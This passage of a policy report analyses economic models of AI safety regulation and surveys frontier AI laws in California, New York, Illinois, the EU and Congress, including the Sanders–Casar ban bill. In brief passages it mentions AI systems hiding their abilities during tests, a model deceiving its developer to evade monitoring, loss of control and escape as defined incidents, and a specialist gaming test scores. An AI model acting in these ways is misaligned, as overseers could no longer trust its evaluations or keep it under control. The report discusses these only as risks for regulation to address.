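| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Generalist 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
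| Generalist 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strong floor on the specialist alone makes the product safe. The generalist has to do some of the safety work, because the specialist would otherwise leave the market. But the generalist does only enough to keep the specialist from leaving, and it takes all the profit. A floor on the generalist alone has the opposite effect, because the specialist benefits from the generalist's extra work without doing more itself.

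With both floors, safety doubles and both companies earn a third more than they would without any law. They could not reach this result by agreement alone. If each agreed to do 0.5, the specialist, which moves last, would gain by adding only 0.25, which leads to the outcome in the fourth row of the table. The generalist, foreseeing this, would not do its half. The law acts as a commitment device because it makes the promise credible by removing the option to break it.

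Laufer and colleagues also prove more generally that, starting from the unregulated outcome, a law that makes each company do slightly more safety work always raises both companies' profits. In the example, the companies gain from any pair of floors that splits the work equally, as long as the final safety level stays below 1.5. Between 1.5 and 2 they earn less than with no law, and above 2 they would not make the product. A government that wants a level above 1.5 should therefore expect the companies to resist.

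The paper suggests that this may be why some AI companies call for regulation. That is possible, but a large developer might also favour rules that burden smaller rivals more, and a model with a single generalist cannot be used to distinguish the two motives. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar argument about rival developers. One careless company could cause an accident that turns the public against the whole industry, so requiring insurance might raise every developer's profits.

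### Competing firms that depend on one provider

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider that sells access to its model to two or more competing firms, rather than to a single specialist with no competitors. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelled bookings. The provider does safety training first. Each firm then negotiates its fee with the provider, does further safety training on its own data, and competes for customers.

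A firm's cost per unit sold is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β,

where *k* is the amount of safety data the firm collects and *n* is the amount the provider collects. The second term is the cost of accidents that better training could prevent. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data suits each firm's task less well than the firm's own.

Each firm wants a certain total amount of safety training and makes up whatever the provider's work leaves short. Suppose the firms want 100 units and the provider's work counts for 30 at each firm, so each firm adds 70. If a law raises the provider's contribution to 60, the firms cut theirs to 40 and the products are as safe as before. The law would make them safer only if it required the provider to contribute more than 100. Tsoy writes in the introduction that minimum levels lead to higher safety investment, but the formulas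 support this for a minimum imposed on the provider only if that minimum exceeds what the firms already want.

A floor on the firms works more directly. It raises the final level of safety only if it is set above 100. In that case the provider does at least as much as before, because its training now saves the firms work they would otherwise have to do. However, strict floors may lead the firms to give up using AI, and a strict floor on the provider may drive it out of the market.

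Tsoy also finds a collective-action problem. The firms as a group would pay the provider to do more safety training, but each negotiates separately and has no reason to pay for it alone. Training by the provider is often the cheapest option because it helps every firm at once, but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. If it charges a flat subscription and has the same bargaining power as each firm, it keeps half the benefit. With ρ = 0.5, and as long as the firms still do some safety training themselves, it collects only about a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry.

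Competition, however, leads firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because safer products lower a firm's costs and let it take sales from its rivals. As long as they do, the provider's neglect of safety mostly wastes money, because the firms make up the missing work at greater expense. Once the provider does all the safety training, any shortfall makes the products less safe.

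### Why one model backfires and the other does not

A weak minimum safety requirement for the firms that adapt a model can reduce safety in Laufer and colleagues' game but has no effect in Tsoy's. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simple cost function and its treatment of competition and bargaining.

The timing of the bargain probably matters a great deal. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, the companies fix the split before the generalist does its safety work, so the generalist can cut that work and keep its share. In Tsoy's analysis, the provider negotiates its fee afterwards, when the firms can see what they are buying, and a less safe model earns a lower fee.

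Neither paper does so, but a fee of Tsoy's kind can be added to the earlier example. The specialist keeps all the revenue and pays half of its gain as a flat fee, which the companies settle once the generalist has finished. With no floor, the generalist does 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.5, for a total of 0.75. Floors below 0.75 don't change this, and a floor of 0.9 raises the generalist's work to 0.3, so the floor no longer backfires.

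Whether a weak safety floor is dangerous therefore depends on contracts. A firm that has signed a long revenue-sharing agreement is exposed, while one that can test each new model before agreeing on a price is much less exposed. A frontier developer that sells finished products under its own name has no other firm to pass the safety work to.

Both models also deal with modest harms. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk and assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as developers collect more safety data. This is reasonable for rude or careless chatbots, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for an AI system that hides its abilities during tests.

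### Subsidies and the price of compute

A government could also subsidize safety work instead of requiring it. In Tsoy's model, the subsidy has to go to whoever would do the next unit of safety work. If the firms do some safety work themselves, a subsidy to them makes products safer, while a modest subsidy to the provider only replaces work the firms would have done. If the provider does all the safety work, the subsidy should go to the provider. Larger fines for accidents increase safety work in either case, though they also reduce profits. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost back to the firms.

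Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine a blunter tool, the price of compute. Their developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a prize, and a disaster costs everyone. The two outputs are

performance: *p* = *B X*ₚ^β

safety: *s* = *A X*ₛ^α *p*^(−θ)

Here *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the compute for each purpose, and *s* is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so *s* = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. The important quantity is θ, which measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. If θ is 1.5, a 1% gain in performance lowers *s* by about 1.5% unless the developer does more safety work.

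For identical developers, more expensive compute makes AI safer if θ is greater than α/β, and less safe if θ is smaller. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its compute for both performance and safety. If θ is 1.5, *s* falls by 16%, because the extra performance reduces safety more than the extra safety work increases it. If θ is 0.5, *s* rises by 19%. When θ is greater than α/β, a tax on compute would therefore make AI safer and a subsidy would make it more dangerous. Falling chip prices would also make it more dangerous, even without any change in policy.

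Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which the helpfulness and the harmlessness of language models improved similarly with size, which suggests that cheap compute could be benign. But the experiment tested how chatbots behave in conversation, not whether developers could control a system more capable than themselves.

A discount for a single developer has less predictable effects. Unless θ is low, a moderate discount makes a disaster more likely, while a very large one makes it very unlikely, because the favoured developer no longer has to worry about its rival and can use its cheap compute for safety. Such a large discount effectively creates a monopoly, which fits Gan's finding that labs race less when there are fewer of them. The result assumes that the developer wants only to win, since a company that valued capability for its own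 sake would keep spending on it.

It might seem obvious that a discount should go to the more careful developer, but this depends on what careful means.

- One developer may think that safety is hard to achieve while its rival thinks it is easy. If the gap between them is very large, and only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the careful one is better. If the gap is moderate, helping the careful one can be worse than helping the rival.
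- One developer may simply have more to lose from a disaster. In many of the cases that the researchers calculated, it is then better to help the *less* careful one. A discount for the careful developer puts pressure on its rival, which responds by cutting corners. The careful developer cuts fewer corners when it falls behind.

The researchers could not prove these results, so they solved the model by computer for many combinations of values and reported the patterns that held in all of them. Their discount applies to compute for any purpose. They do not study offering it in return for a promised level of safety, which they leave for later work. The earlier model by Han and colleagues rewards safe work directly. According to Jensen and colleagues, such rewards reduce risk in that model without suppressing useful innovation, whereas penalties can suppress it.

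AI companies can also have conflicting interests over compute subsidies. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds, in an economic model, that these subsidies always raise the profits of the company that provides the general-purpose AI, but when computing is expensive they can lower the profits of the firms that adapt it.

### If companies can pass the test without becoming safer

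The results on minimum safety levels assume that a regulator can measure safety and punish anyone who falls short. Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. A subsidy for safety work also requires measurement, because a developer could otherwise relabel its ordinary research as safety work. A tax or discount on compute avoids the need to measure safety, since the government only has to know how much compute a company buys, but the government has no say in how the company uses that compute.

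Suppose instead that the regulator relies on a test score, and that the specialist can raise the score by training its product on the test questions. This costs a quarter as much as the same amount of real safety work. If the generalist complies honestly with the law that helped both companies, with floors of 0.5 and 1, the specialist's cheapest way to pass is now to add 0.3 of real safety and 0.2 of test preparation. The product scores 1, but its true safety is 0.8.

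That is still better than the 0.5 the companies would reach with no law. But the generalist now earns 0.15, less than the 0.188 it would earn without the law, so it no longer has a reason to support the law. The law helped the generalist only because the generalist could rely on the specialist to contribute.

Raising the floor is a poor remedy because, in this example, each further unit on the specialist's floor adds 0.2 of real safety and 0.8 of test preparation. If customers also trust the score, test preparation brings in revenue, and the specialist goes back to adding 0.25 of real safety, as if it faced no floor. A misleading score could also lead firms to go too fast if they try to stay within a safety threshold, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but overestimate how safe their systems are.

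Enforcement can also fail because the inspectors have little reason to do their work. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model users who decide whether to adopt AI, developers who decide whether to comply, and regulators who decide whether to enforce the rules. The regulators may be private audit firms. In each group, people copy whoever is doing better. Developers gain by complying only if

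penalty × share of users who adopt × share of regulators who enforce > cost of complying.

If the penalty is ten times the cost of complying and everyone uses AI, developers comply only if at least a tenth of regulators enforce the rules. But enforcement costs money, and in the basic model regulators receive the same funding whether they enforce or not. They gradually stop enforcing, and once none do, no penalty is large enough to make developers comply.

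Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. The first is for the government to reward regulators for each violation they catch, which produces some safe development if AI is not too risky for users. But once every developer complies, regulators have no violations to catch and lose this incentive to enforce the rules. The second is to publish each regulator's record so that users can refuse products approved by a lax one. Regulators in the model receive funding only when people adopt AI, so a bad reputation costs them money even when every developer complies. This works if enforcement is cheap enough and users can tell strict regulators from lax ones.

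## Laws that require safety work in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers to plan how they will manage severe risks, follow the plan and report on it. No current frontier AI law sets a minimum level of safety like those that Laufer and colleagues and Tsoy analysed. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, the American laws took this form after the strictest state bills failed, and the ones that passed mostly require what large developers were already doing.

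### What the three states require

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). That count includes post-training, but the definition doesn't mention failed runs or the compute used to make synthetic data. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so an independent start-up with no sales would be exempt from them even if it had raised billions from investors.

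A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

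The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. It must review the framework every year and can change it at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

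With each new model, the developer publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

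SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, the incident counts even without harm, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody and did little damage, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents' conduct met that last description.

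Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a set of negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions and ten topics almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and must describe their practices "in detail". A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can add reporting requirements without new legislation. Unlike California's law, the act contains no whistleblower protections.

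New York also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state until they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs. The requirement resembles a licence, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the office does not assess whether the model is safe.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits. Under the act, developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee from January 2027, and must have a framework and an annual audit from January 2028.

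The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure. The audit report must also assess the developer's internal controls and explain any material deviation from the rules. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report and a summary within 30 days of receiving it. CSIS reports that legislators in California and New York had considered requiring outside checks but dropped the requirement from the final texts.

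### What the European Union requires

According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Models with "systemic risk" face heavier duties. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The provider's revenue does not affect whether a model is classified this way.

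Providers of these models must test them, including by attacking them as a malicious user might. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Systemic risks include mass casualties as well as harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet these duties, and following it makes compliance easier to show. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code has three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Some of its security measures are concrete, such as multi-factor authentication and limits on sharing accounts.

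| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
| Revenue needed for the full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
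| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year | Not required by the Act |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### Processes, results and expenses

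Suppose a government wants to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. It could require a process, such as testing each model for this ability and publishing the findings. It could require a result, such as each model giving expert testers useful help in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts. Or it could require each developer to commit resources, such as 10% of its compute, to research on preventing misuse.

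A required process is easy to check, but the developer can comply with a poor test, or run a good one and release the model anyway. A required result is closer to what the government wants, but somebody has to measure it, and the developer can prepare its model for the measurement, as the specialist did in the earlier example of a misleading test score. A required expense guarantees that the developer spends money or compute, though it may relabel ordinary research as safety work or spend the money badly.

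Almost all of the requirements in the three state laws concern process. A developer has to describe how it applies safeguards, but the laws set no standard for how well the safeguards must work. EU law comes closer to requiring a result. A provider must mitigate systemic risks and achieve an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, though regulators and courts will have to decide what is adequate.

None of the four laws sets an amount that developers must spend on safety. Developers will have to pay for the Illinois auditor and for the state offices in New York and Illinois, but none of that money goes to research on making models safer.

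None of these laws caps capability. The FLOP thresholds determine who has duties but don't forbid anyone to train a larger model. As a last resort, the Commission can require a provider to withdraw a model from the European market, but the provider could go on training its successor.

A company can, however, impose a limit on itself. If its framework includes a promise to stop training when a model passes a certain test, California can fine it for continuing. Companies that sign the EU's Code also set their own criteria for acceptable risk and commit to using them when deciding whether to proceed with a model. An effort rule can therefore become a conditional rule, but the company largely chooses the terms.

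### Why a thin framework is the safer choice

Because the states can punish a developer for breaking its own framework, every specific promise creates a risk of penalties. Suppose one company promises not to release a model until outside biologists have tested it for eight weeks, while another promises to consult outside experts "where appropriate". Both have addressed the required topic. If a rival then announces a strong new model and both companies release theirs after three weeks of testing, only the first company has broken its framework, even though both did the same thing.

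The expected fine for making a promise is roughly

chance of breaking it × chance that the state finds out × fine.

If the first company has a 20% chance of breaking its promise and a 50% chance of getting caught if it does, a $1 million fine costs it $100,000 on average. An annual audit that raises the chance of detection to 90% would increase that cost to $180,000. Audits make existing promises more reliable, but they give companies a reason to promise less.

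These sums are trivial for a frontier developer, so the embarrassment of a public violation is probably a stronger reason to keep a framework vague. The first company can also avoid a violation by weakening its framework before the release. The California text appears to let it publish the change and its reasons up to 30 days later.

A demanding framework also has advantages. A company that would do the eight weeks of testing anyway loses little by promising it, and the promise may reassure business customers and attract safety researchers. A demanding framework can also put pressure on rivals, because all three states require developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and a measure becomes harder to leave out as more companies adopt it.

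The laws also limit how thin a framework can get. A company violates them if its framework skips a required topic. It also violates them if it makes a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to ask for more detail. A vague document protects a company less in the EU, because the Act itself requires companies to mitigate risks and the Commission can examine the model. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, too short a time to tell whether frameworks are becoming thinner or more demanding.

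### Whether the fines matter

The highest fine for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, an invented but realistic figure, earns that in less than 11 minutes. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, which the same developer would earn in under two hours. The European maximum of 3% of yearly revenue would cost it $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

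In the example at the start of the report, releasing a model a month early earned $1 billion. If the early release broke a state law once, the developer would keep nearly all of that gain even after paying the maximum fine. New York or Illinois would have to prove 334 separate violations for the fines to reach $1 billion. The European fine would deter a developer that put its chance of paying the maximum above two-thirds.

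The state laws also require smaller frontier developers to publish basic information about each model and report incidents, but only large developers face penalties for failing to do so.

How likely enforcement is depends partly on how regulators are funded. New York and Illinois will charge developers for the cost of running the system, whether or not officials catch any violators. In the basic model of Alalawi and colleagues, regulators funded this way gradually stop enforcing the rules. The paper also tests two remedies, and Illinois has something like both. Fines go into one of the attorney general's funds, which gives the only official who can sue for them a small reward for catching violators. Developers must also publish the audit reports, so outsiders may learn over time which auditors are lax.

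A lawsuit could hurt a company more than the fine, because customers and investors would notice if a state accused a developer of misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The harm would be greatest for a company whose business depends on a reputation for safety.

### What enforcement has produced so far

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also commission independent evaluations, with access to source code (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

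It used the first of these powers within weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They are a preliminary step that may lead to formal investigations, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

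The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. Not receiving a request therefore does not show that a company is unimportant or has satisfied the regulator.

The Commission's AI Office, which handles this work, is small. It has 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is little more than one safety employee for each company that received questions.

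Evidence from the American states will come later. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish summaries of reported incidents, with names removed. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's is due by January 2029. As of December 2026, neither New York nor Illinois can enforce its law yet.

### The federal position in December 2026

Congress has passed no comparable law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that several bills and drafts were circulating, with no agreement on the main ideas or on whether federal rules should override state rules. Democrats will control Congress from January, but President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

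The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws, and an executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court. The administration became more concerned about safety in April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities. CSIS reports that the White House briefly considered mandatory review before release, but the order it issued in June only created a voluntary way for companies to give the government early access to their models.

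The most developed federal bill of this kind is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, after circulating a longer draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), which dates the introduction to June, reports that the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November.

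As introduced, the bill resembles the state laws but adds several duties and powers. Every developer above 10^26 FLOP would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. The definition of a large developer counts spending on AI as well as revenue, so it covers rich companies that sell little. About five of the largest would have to retain a licensed organisation to assess them continuously. A loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified.

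The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, about 7% of daily revenue for the company with $50 billion in annual revenue. None of the three state laws grants this power.

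The Secretary might not learn of the danger in time. Only the organisations that assess the largest developers would have to alert the Secretary, and the bill gives officials no power to demand documents when they investigate an incident. Because the risk must be imminent, the Secretary also could not use the power to keep the whole industry at a slower pace for years.

The bill would impose federal duties on developers but override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, including those in the three laws described above. If a court later struck down the federal duties, the override might survive, because no clause ties the two together. Developers would then have fewer obligations than they have now. The bill also leaves out the whistleblower protection that the June draft contained.

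The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than any of these laws. Trump signed it with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Its audits are voluntary, and Trump calls his approach "self-policing", though AP reports that the accord leaves room for later regulation.

In simulations by Han and colleagues, voluntary pledges made AI development safer when signatories that broke them faced punishment. The Accord sets no penalties for breaking its voluntary measures, but state law may provide a limited one. California can fine a large developer for a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A signatory that falsely claimed to have passed an outside safety audit might therefore be liable, but one that openly abandoned the Accord would not.

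### What these laws achieve and what they leave to the companies

Supporters can point first to the information these laws give governments. Without SB 53, California would have no right to regular reports on the dangers of models that a company uses only internally. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when rivals see a new capability sooner, but the states keep the reports on internal use confidential. The laws therefore do more to help governments notice danger than to help competitors trust each other. Protected whistleblowers are useful because they can contradict a company's own account.

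The laws also cost little to follow. The California legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, so they may not have to change much. The main burden falls on companies that had been doing less, and the revenue threshold spares most small firms. The law still makes it harder for the major developers to quietly drop a safety practice when competition gets tougher.

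Later rules can build on these laws, because a government that wants to limit speed or risk needs to know which companies are at the frontier, what their models can do and how often something goes wrong. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, so they need not keep an outdated threshold. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as a move from disclosure to verification. The FRONTIER Act adopts much of the same structure.

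The main objection to these laws is that they let companies decide how fast to develop models. A developer could meet every requirement in the three states and still produce its next model in half the time. Faster development would also make the information they require less useful, since an annual audit may describe models the company has already replaced. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. Better information would reduce the danger only if someone had the power to act on it and was willing to do so.

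The laws' sponsors accept much of this objection. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, September 2026) called on developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The sponsors did not see it as a substitute for legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. In Gan's model, developers would not keep such a pledge. Outside verification could expose a developer that broke it, but none of the three state laws would allow anyone to punish that developer for going too fast, unless it had written the limit into its own framework.

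## Bills that would stop training above a compute threshold

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would stop work on all of the largest models, including those in which no one had found a danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

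### What the bill would forbid

The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause would apply to "advanced" AI systems, which the sponsors' summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend on how fast the government hires people and writes regulations, and a president could shorten it by rushing out lenient rules or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

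Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would thus first limit the speed of development and later allow development under these conditions.

The permanent ban covers superintelligence, which the sponsors define differently in two documents. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance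 across most domains. A chatbot that equals people at translation, programming and exam questions might meet the summary's definition but not the press release's. Both documents also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

Casar told reporters that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch. The difference matters because a ban on any system able to deceive people could apply to models already in use, including some far below the compute threshold.

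People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A large developer could easily afford the fines in the state laws, but its executives would have to serve a prison sentence personally.

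The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Senate version, S. 5493, and the House version, H.R. 10538, were both still in committee after the November elections. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Landes doubts that they would all support 20-year sentences, and the president could veto the bill. In September, Trump said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

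Some people in the industry support the Sanders bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a more measured approach.

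### When a threshold forbids instead of triggering duties

The EU's AI Act also sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, but it allows companies to train models above that if they accept heavier duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers training models above 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Another Senate bill, described in Biometric Update's *bill before congress would push federal oversight into frontier ai*, would require developers above 10^26 to join a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

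A badly placed threshold does more damage when it forbids training than when it triggers safety requirements. Suppose a company wants to use 5 × 10^25 operations to train a harmless model that translates legal documents. In the EU, the company might have to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork, but under the Sanders–Casar bill it could not build the model until the pause ended. If a dangerous model needs only 9 × 10^24 operations, the European Commission can still designate it as a systemic risk. The American pause would not apply to it, though the bans on superintelligence and its precursors might. The pause would also give developers a strong reason to train models just below the threshold.

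A threshold of 10^25 operations is also low for today's largest companies. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a developer would reach the threshold in 29 days with 10,000 chips, or in 14 hours with 500,000. The pause would therefore stop a leading developer from training almost any large new model from scratch, including many that are no more capable than the ones it already sells.

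### Why legislators reach for compute

Before starting a training run, a developer can calculate how many operations it will take, but may not know what the model can do until the run is over. This matters if a law carries prison sentences, because an executive can tell whether a planned run exceeds 10^25 operations but may honestly misjudge whether the model will surpass people in most domains.

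A large training run occupies many physical chips for a long time, and companies already track how they use their chips. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof that compares ways to slow AI, argues that this makes compute caps easier to monitor than other tools, and that a large training run is harder to disguise than a collection of small experiments. Training compute also correlates strongly with capability, so limiting it slows progress, at least at first.

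Officials enforcing a cap don't have to decide whether a model is safe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose risk estimate Gan used, think nobody can yet make that decision reliably. According to Common Dreams, they warned that judging models one at a time could let companies continue dangerous work with official approval. Their warning supports the pause but also counts against the charters that would replace it, because the new department would have to make these judgments.

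A compute cap also leaves officials less room for favouritism. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that the same limit applies to all frontier developers, so a government cannot easily use it to punish a company it dislikes. An official could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but investigators can prove a company exceeded the limit more easily than they can prove a risk assessor was biased.

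If harm rises sharply beyond some level of capability, Weitzman's reasoning also favours capping compute over taxing it, although nobody knows in advance how much business a cap would destroy.

### How the limit weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, for example by choosing better data or changing the model's design. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a run of 10^25 operations achieves what used to take

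10^25 × *g*^*t* operations.

The table shows how much this matters at two assumed rates.

| Time since the limit took effect | Algorithms 3 times as efficient each year | Algorithms 6 times as efficient each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 years | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 |

A developer that obeys the limit could match a model that once took 10^26 operations, the threshold in the three state laws, after about 25 months at the lower rate or 15 months at the higher rate. The true rate is hard to estimate, partly because some methods help large models much more than small ones.

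A government could lower the limit as algorithms improve. To hold capability constant for two years, it would have to cut a limit of 10^25 operations to 1.1 × 10^24 at the lower rate of improvement, or to 2.8 × 10^23 at the higher rate. A developer with 300 of the chips described above could complete a run of 2.8 × 10^23 operations in 27 days, so inspectors would have to extend their monitoring from companies with many thousands of chips to universities and small start-ups.

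The limit would also have to change quickly. Under the other Senate bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. If approval took a year, algorithms could become three or six times as efficient in the meantime.

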